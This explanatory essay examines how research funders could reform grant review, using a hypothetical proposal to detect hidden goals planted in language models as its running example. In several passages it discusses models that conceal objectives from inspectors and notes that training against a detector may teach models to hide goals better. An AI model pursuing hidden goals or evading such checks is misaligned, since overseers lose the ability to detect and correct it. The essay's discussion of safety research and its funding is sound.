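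Funders can answer some questions much sooner. In what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, the panel makes the real awards while researchers work out which awards a draw from the same proposals could have produced. If a panel funds 10 of 100 fundable proposals, the researchers can calculate the exact probability that a draw would include at least five led by women. But they can't learn how the unfunded projects would have turned out.

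A funder can also randomly assign review panels to different selection methods and compare what they choose. *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) proposes that a random subset of certain NIH panels use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for a proposal uses *n*² of a reviewer's credits. A reviewer with 16 credits could give one vote to each of 16 proposals or four votes to a single favorite, so she could show strong support for one proposal by giving up a lot of influence over the others. Azoulay expects the test to be inexpensive and its results immediate, because it measures only whether these panels pick riskier science, not whether the science succeeds.

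### The new metascience offices

Agencies are now setting up offices that could run such tests. NSF's Office of Metascience, within the director's office, will study how scientists respond to new review and funding methods. Stone has promised that it will be "scaling what works and retiring what does not". As of October 8, 2026, NSF had not yet advertised for someone to lead the office.

Stone's plans for experiments include golden tickets, distributed review and new measures for identifying novel research, but not a lottery. Better measures of novelty could matter as much as any new review method, because without them NSF might run a fair comparison but measure the wrong outcome.

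NSF also agreed on October 8 to work with UKRI, whose Metascience Unit has already tested partial randomization and distributed review (NSF, 2026). The agencies intend to cooperate on measuring research productivity, improving review, studying how scientists use new tools, and analyzing data responsibly. They have not named any joint experiments, but say they will formalize the partnership and look for the first projects in the coming months. If both agencies ran the same test, they could combine their results into a larger sample, though their applicants and rules differ.

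NIH's counterpart is the Office of Research Economics, Planning, and Analysis. *Proposed DPCPSI Reorganization and Replicability Initiatives* (Randolph, 2026) describes a plan for the office to develop a metascience strategy for the whole agency, lead efforts to repeat important studies, and take over two existing offices that evaluate programs and analyze NIH's grants. In July 2026 the Institute for Progress reported that NIH was still setting it up. The think tank warns against mixing metascience with routine reporting, as NIH's plan seems to do, because earlier evaluation offices were overwhelmed by compliance work.

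The Institute for Progress also suggests giving programs extra money for control groups, so that they don't have to use part of their own budgets to participate. It wants the new offices to organize agencies' data on unsuccessful applications, which researchers need to compare winners with losers but mostly can't see from outside the agencies.

FAS's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* cautions that such offices may lack the authority, money and trained staff to do their job. Others doubt their independence. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026), Mary Feeney, who used to run NSF's science of science program, says that many people at NSF probably want such an office, but that it has to be independent and trusted rather than serve a political agenda.

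NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* promises "full transparency" about its experiments and findings. Even if NSF publishes its results, officials could still look at them first and then pick whichever measure favored the method they preferred. Stafford and colleagues want funders to declare their main outcome before a trial starts, and NSF could do this for golden tickets before any reviewer uses one.

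## Would these reforms help speculative AI safety proposals?

If NSF tried golden tickets or lotteries on AI safety research, it would have little to compare the results with. It ran a program for such research in 2023 and 2024, but the public evidence from it is the text of the call and a list of winners. NSF doesn't seem to have published how many proposals it rejected, who wrote them or how reviewers scored them, so nobody outside the agency can say whether its panels treat speculative AI safety proposals worse than others.

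### What NSF asked for and what it funded

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million contribution. The arrangement took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement for the AI safety community.

On paper, the call suited the hidden-goals proposal. A team could request up to $800,000 for up to three years. NSF wanted, among other things, ways to inspect a model's internal logic for behavior that outside testing would miss. Its examples of bad behavior included a system that competently achieves an objective nobody intended.

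The other requirements were harder to meet. Every team had to define safety for its system, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and show how it would validate that claim. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section. The hidden-goals team can promise a test result, but not that a system is safe. It could claim that inspectors will find 90% of planted goals, but it would then have to list the assumption that planted goals resemble natural ones, which the theorist doubts.

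NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Planting a secret goal in a model is roughly what a saboteur would do, so a strict program officer might have ruled the experiment out.

In October 2023 NSF announced 11 projects that would share $10.9 million. Judging by their summaries, eight concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other systems that must act safely in changing conditions. Two concern generative AI: a Harvard project on theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behavior, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking what such systems produce. No summary mentions searching a model for a concealed goal.

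This list doesn't prove that panels are timid, since few people may have proposed anything speculative. Michael Littman, who ran one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that the agency had received "some really fantastic proposals", but he didn't say how many or on what. Some people in the AI safety community had worried that the money would mostly go to academics who relabeled their existing work as safety. The list is consistent with that worry, but it could also reflect the call's request for rigorous guarantees, which engineers who work on aircraft and power grids have long had to provide.

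If NSF's call for proposals itself kept speculative work away, no lottery or golden ticket could help, and NSF would have to rewrite the call.

Under their partnership with NSF, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures had access to the missing evidence. They could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews and panel summaries, though NSF made the decisions. NSF treats reviews as confidential, but it could let researchers study them under the same conditions. The program had only two deadlines, and NSF has since archived it.

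### A faster call with a narrower door

In June 2026 NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a program for university research on AI and national security. Two of its three themes are close to the hidden-goals proposal: interpretability (making a model's behavior understandable to people) and control (keeping that behavior within limits people can check). The third is resistance to deliberate attack, which the 2023 program excluded.

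AI Forge selects projects through a governing council instead of an ordinary panel. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, universities submit five-page abstracts, and the council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each project lasts 12 months, and its budget could not exceed $1.5 million in the first cycle. The organizers expect to issue a new call and revise the list of research challenges about every six months.

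This suits a fast-moving field much better than a three-year grant, but it still relies on consensus at an earlier stage. Government agencies and AI companies met to agree on 15 research challenges, and every abstract has to address one of them. An idea that none of these organizations had thought of, or that only one of them liked, may not fit the list.

Each university may also submit only one abstract per cycle. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, and DARPA planned to make several awards. If 129 universities each submit an abstract and six win, the chance of winning is just under 5%. If the hidden-goals team must first beat four equally good teams at its own university, its overall chance is about 1%. A golden ticket on the governing council would not help a proposal that the university didn't submit.

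GovSignals listed no active projects on its undated page, so it is too early to judge what the council likes.

### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

Speculative AI safety proposals can fail for several different reasons, and a reform that fixes one can be useless for another.

A lottery would help proposals that are sound but not quite good enough to win. AI safety funders have a special reason to use one, because reviewers have no common scale for comparing a safer delivery robot with a method for finding hidden goals. But a small draw can produce a lopsided set of projects. If 18 proposals qualify for nine awards and three of the proposals are about hidden goals, there is a 10% chance that none of those three wins. NSF could prevent this by holding a separate draw for each topic.

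The hidden-goals proposal is divisive, so a golden ticket suits it better, as long as someone on the panel wants to use one on it. Three reviewers from control engineering and robotics might each politely rate the proposal Good without any of them wanting to use a ticket.

Speed matters when a new model or someone else's paper can make the work outdated. This has more or less happened to the hidden-goals team. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained one model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three of the teams succeeded. A university team that had applied to NSF a year earlier might have been hiring its first student when the paper came out. The larger experiment, with many models, half of them unaltered, would still be worth doing, but the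 team would want to change its plan.

A quick decision solves only part of this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a result loses half its value every 18 months and that the team publishes everything at the end. The table shows how much value is left at publication.

| | Eight months from call to award | Three weeks from call to award |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year project | 18% | 24% |
| One-year project | 46% | 61% |

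NSF's 2023 program took about eight months from publishing the call to announcing the winners. Cutting that to three weeks would help, but shortening the project would help far more, if a year is long enough to learn something. AI Forge's 12-month limit may therefore be more useful to safety researchers than a 48-hour decision on a three-year grant.

Some work, such as maintaining the shared library of altered models, needs an FRO's engineers more than it needs a friendlier panel.

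### FROs for AI security

The most developed FRO proposal in this area is about security. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose spending $100 million on an FRO that would use AI to translate widely used open-source software into Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors that attackers often exploit. The goal is to translate 100 million lines of code by 2030.

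This fits the FRO model because almost nobody disputes that the errors are dangerous, and engineers can count the translated lines and test whether the new programs behave like the old ones. The main uncertainty is cost. AI has become much better at this kind of programming since 2025, so a team starting now might need less money or a different plan, and a fixed five-year budget would be a mistake.

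The hardware project in Convergent Research's residency with ARIA is another candidate, though a residency is only a first step toward an FRO. NSF's X-Labs might pay for something similar, but NSF chooses the topics. One topic, added in September 2026, is AI for physical systems, which doesn't obviously cover hidden goals in language models.

Focused research organizations (FROs) are much less suitable for the disputed part of AI safety, but an FRO could still build things that are useful under several theories, such as secure computers on which outside researchers can inspect powerful models.

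### Funders that already use champions

Private funders of AI safety have used versions of these reforms for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method, the S-Process, combines an algorithm with a series of meetings to produce funding recommendations once or twice a year.

Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars to an organization would be, and how quickly that value falls as the organization gets more. The software then lets the recommenders take turns assigning money to whatever they each value most. An organization can therefore get money because one recommender is excited about it.

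In a simplified version, the three reviewers of the hidden-goals proposal each have $300,000 to assign. The enthusiast gives it all to the hidden-goals team, and the other two back rival projects. The team therefore gets half its request. It would have received the full $600,000 with a golden ticket and nothing under a ranking by average score. Half the money might pay for a smaller experiment, which seems a reasonable response to a proposal that experts disagree about.

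The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) still makes some use of averages. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that in 2024 it also gave an allocation to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary recommender who holds the average opinion. An applicant could therefore benefit from either one strong supporter or mild approval from all the recommenders, and a public agency could copy the idea by dividing its budget between these two kinds of support.

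| SFF round | Amount expected | Amount distributed or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million | due in fall 2026 |

Both completed rounds exceeded the top of their range. A donor who likes the applications can simply add money, but an NSF program officer can't. (The money also goes to causes other than AI safety research. The 2026 round has separate tracks for freedom and fairness, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigns six recommenders and $10–20 million to the main track.)

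### Quick grants that a slower process checks

SFF also makes speculation grants, which let individuals with their own budgets fund an applicant quickly. The same applicants later go through the S-Process, and its recommendations repay the earlier grants, according to a copy of SFF's description on Granted AI. Applicants need a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in the main round, so one person's support gets them both some money and that guarantee.

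Unlike Fast Grants, this arrangement produces a comparison between quick decisions and slower ones. In 2025, speculation grants exceeded what the main round later recommended by $0.59 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. That was less than 2% of the money in the round. In 2024, the excess was $0.85 million, or about 4%.

Those figures are encouraging but don't give an error rate, which would require the total value of speculation grants. The two judgments also aren't independent, because recommenders mostly see applicants whom a speculator has already backed. Agreement between two groups with similar views doesn't show that the research was good.

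NSF could still borrow the design. It could give 20 scientists $200,000 each for small grants, have a panel review the same projects a year later, and refill the budgets of the scientists whose choices the panel would fund again. The danger is that scientists would learn to pick whatever panels like. To avoid that, NSF could base refills on the projects' results.

### Regranting and short forms

Kratsios also recommends that federal agencies use regranting, in which the funder gives scientists budgets and lets them choose the grants. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, probably ran the largest trial of regranting in AI safety and related fields. By mid-2022 it had recruited more than 100 regrantors, who had made roughly 170 grants and investments averaging about $180,000 and totaling about $31 million.

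FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could find out whether the regrantors had chosen well. The fund's staff resigned, and many people never got the money they had been promised. The collapse had nothing to do with regranting, but it showed how much a small field can depend on one donor.

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, runs a smaller program. Its 2025 regrantors each had a budget of at least $100,000, and they post their reasons for each grant online. This is an easy safeguard against favoritism, since anyone can see who funded a friend and how they justified it.

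Coefficient Giving saves applicants time instead. Its 2025 call for technical safety research, with about $40 million available, began with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and only promising applicants had to write a full proposal. The hidden-goals team could find out whether the funder was interested after an afternoon's work, but an unusual idea may need more than 300 words to sound sensible.

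The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs a more conventional program. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project*, published on July 30, 2025, launched a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI follow human intentions. The first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries, came on February 20, 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. According to the project's website, grants can be as large as £1 million, and they average about £450,000 if the first round used the whole £27 million.

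The Alignment Project took just under seven months from launch to awards, hardly faster than NSF's eight. But its call for proposals was written for speculative work, which may matter more than changing how reviewers' votes are counted.

None of these funders seems to have published an independent evaluation of whether its method led to better safety research. Their programs show that champions, regrantors and short application forms are workable, and that people apply.

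### Is the panel timid or uninformed?

Reviewers may not know enough about AI safety to judge speculative proposals. Someone who has spent a career proving that aircraft software is safe, for example, may have no idea whether a method for reading a language model's internal computations is promising. Critics of consensus review usually assume instead that panels recognize bold ideas but are too cautious to fund them.

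There is also some evidence of prejudice against the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed work on aligning AI with human goals as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The article also reports that attitudes are changing, so a panel in 2026 may be friendlier than the one that met in 2023.

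If the problem is that reviewers don't understand the proposals, NSF needs different reviewers, and a golden ticket would only give more power to someone who doesn't understand them. But specialists often know the applicants, and a person who has built a career on interpretability will probably overrate it. NSF could test whether ignorance is the problem by sending the same 50 proposals to a general panel and to one with several safety researchers. If the general reviewers gave low scores and admitted that they were guessing, NSF would know that it needed to recruit different reviewers.

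### One champion can fund something dangerous

Most bad grants only waste money, but an AI safety project can also do harm. A paper on how to plant goals in a model that inspectors can't find is useful to someone who wants to do that. A good detector of such goals can also backfire. If a company trains its models until the detector stops raising alarms, the models may learn to hide their goals better.

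Golden tickets and regranting have a flaw that lotteries mostly avoid, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the one who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate it enough to act when they shouldn't.

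A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. A harmful project has a true value of −1 and a good one has a true value of +1. Five reviewers each estimate a project's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.

| The project gets funded if | Harmful project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| at least one reviewer's estimate is above 0 | 58% | almost 100% |
| most reviewers' estimates are above 0 | 3% | 97% |
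| at least one reviewer's estimate is above 1.3 | 5% | 91% |

With 20 regrantors instead of five reviewers, the chance that at least one would fund the harmful project rises to 97%.

The majority does very well in this table, and defenders of panels could fairly cite it, but the table assumes that all five reviewers are equally well informed and differ only by luck. The argument for golden tickets is that one reviewer sometimes understands a proposal better than the other four, who can outvote that reviewer under majority rule. If the reviewer using the ticket has no better understanding than the others, the ticket mostly rewards overconfidence.

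The last row shows a possible compromise. If a champion has to be much more enthusiastic than usual, the harmful project rarely gets through and the good one usually does. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket tends to raise the enthusiasm required, but it doesn't help if the reviewer is very enthusiastic about a dangerous project.

A better safeguard is to assess harm separately from merit. One champion could be enough to establish that a project is worth funding, while any reviewer could flag it as dangerous. A flag should lead to specialist review instead of automatic rejection. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless project, 41% of harmless projects will get a flag, and rejecting them automatically would restore the veto that golden tickets were meant to remove.

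AI safety already has many independent funders, so a team that NSF turns down can ask someone else. If five existing funders act like the five reviewers in the first row, adding NSF as a sixth would raise the harmful project's chance of being funded from 58% to 65%. Funders could reduce this risk by telling each other when they reject a project as dangerous, but ordinary confidentiality rules make this difficult.

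### Nobody finds out who was right

A funder that gives reviewers more freedom would want to know which of them have good judgment. This is unusually hard to learn in AI safety. If researchers develop a test for hidden goals and no disaster follows, the test may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

The number of projects is also small. NSF expected to make about nine awards in each round of its 2023 program. If it had drawn lots among 18 qualified proposals each time, two rounds would have produced 18 winners and 18 losers, too few to reliably detect even a jump in the success rate from 50% to 80%.

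Funders can get better feedback by favoring proposals whose failure would be obvious. The hidden-goals experiment is one, because the second team either identifies the altered models or doesn't. Reviewers could write down their predictions beforehand, and after a few dozen of these projects NSF would know which reviewers predict accurately. But if the agency funded only projects with a clear test, it would miss theoretical work whose value takes a decade to appear.

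### Does the field need NSF's money?

The hidden-goals team can apply to plenty of other funders. SFF recommended more money in 2025 than NSF's program offered in two years. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, invited proposals in 2026 on why AI models learn goals that fail under pressure, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. That is close to the theorist's question. If NSF's panels do reject speculative safety work, private donors may support much of it, and reform at NSF would change less here than in a field without such donors.

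Some people in the community go further and say that government money distorts research, because applicants bend their projects to fit what an agency wants. Applicants probably do this, but they can also bend their projects to fit what private donors want.

Dori-Hacohen, who wanted more federal funding, responded to such doubts by saying that AI safety was getting very little of it and that NSF grants make a field look more legitimate. That legitimacy can help a young professor whose tenure committee has never heard of SFF. A public call also lets students with no contacts in the safety community apply.

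Public money also gives researchers some independence from the companies whose products they study. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and the UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. There is no sign that these companies influenced the grants, but a researcher trying to show that a company's model hides its goals might prefer other funding.

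### The theorist may be right

If researchers can learn nothing about natural goals from planted ones, then the theorist was the only reviewer on the panel who was right, and a golden ticket would have let another reviewer overrule the theorist.

The funder can't know in advance whether planted goals resemble natural ones closely enough for the $600,000 experiment to be useful, but it can spend less than that to find out. If the chance is, say, 30% and NSF funds such proposals outright, it spends an average of $2 million for each useful result.

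NSF could instead begin with a fast grant of $60,000 to test the theorist's objection. The team would reward a few small models for slightly the wrong thing, so that unwanted goals arise during training without anyone planting them, and check whether the same technique finds those goals too. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the pilot could be wrong. If it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, NSF would go on to fund 38% of the full experiments, and 24% of the original proposals would lead to a useful result. The average cost per useful result would fall to $1.2 million.

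The saving depends on whether the pilot tests the disputed premise. A pilot with ten more planted goals would mostly appeal to the reviewer who already liked the idea. Before releasing the money, NSF could ask the theorist what result would convince them.
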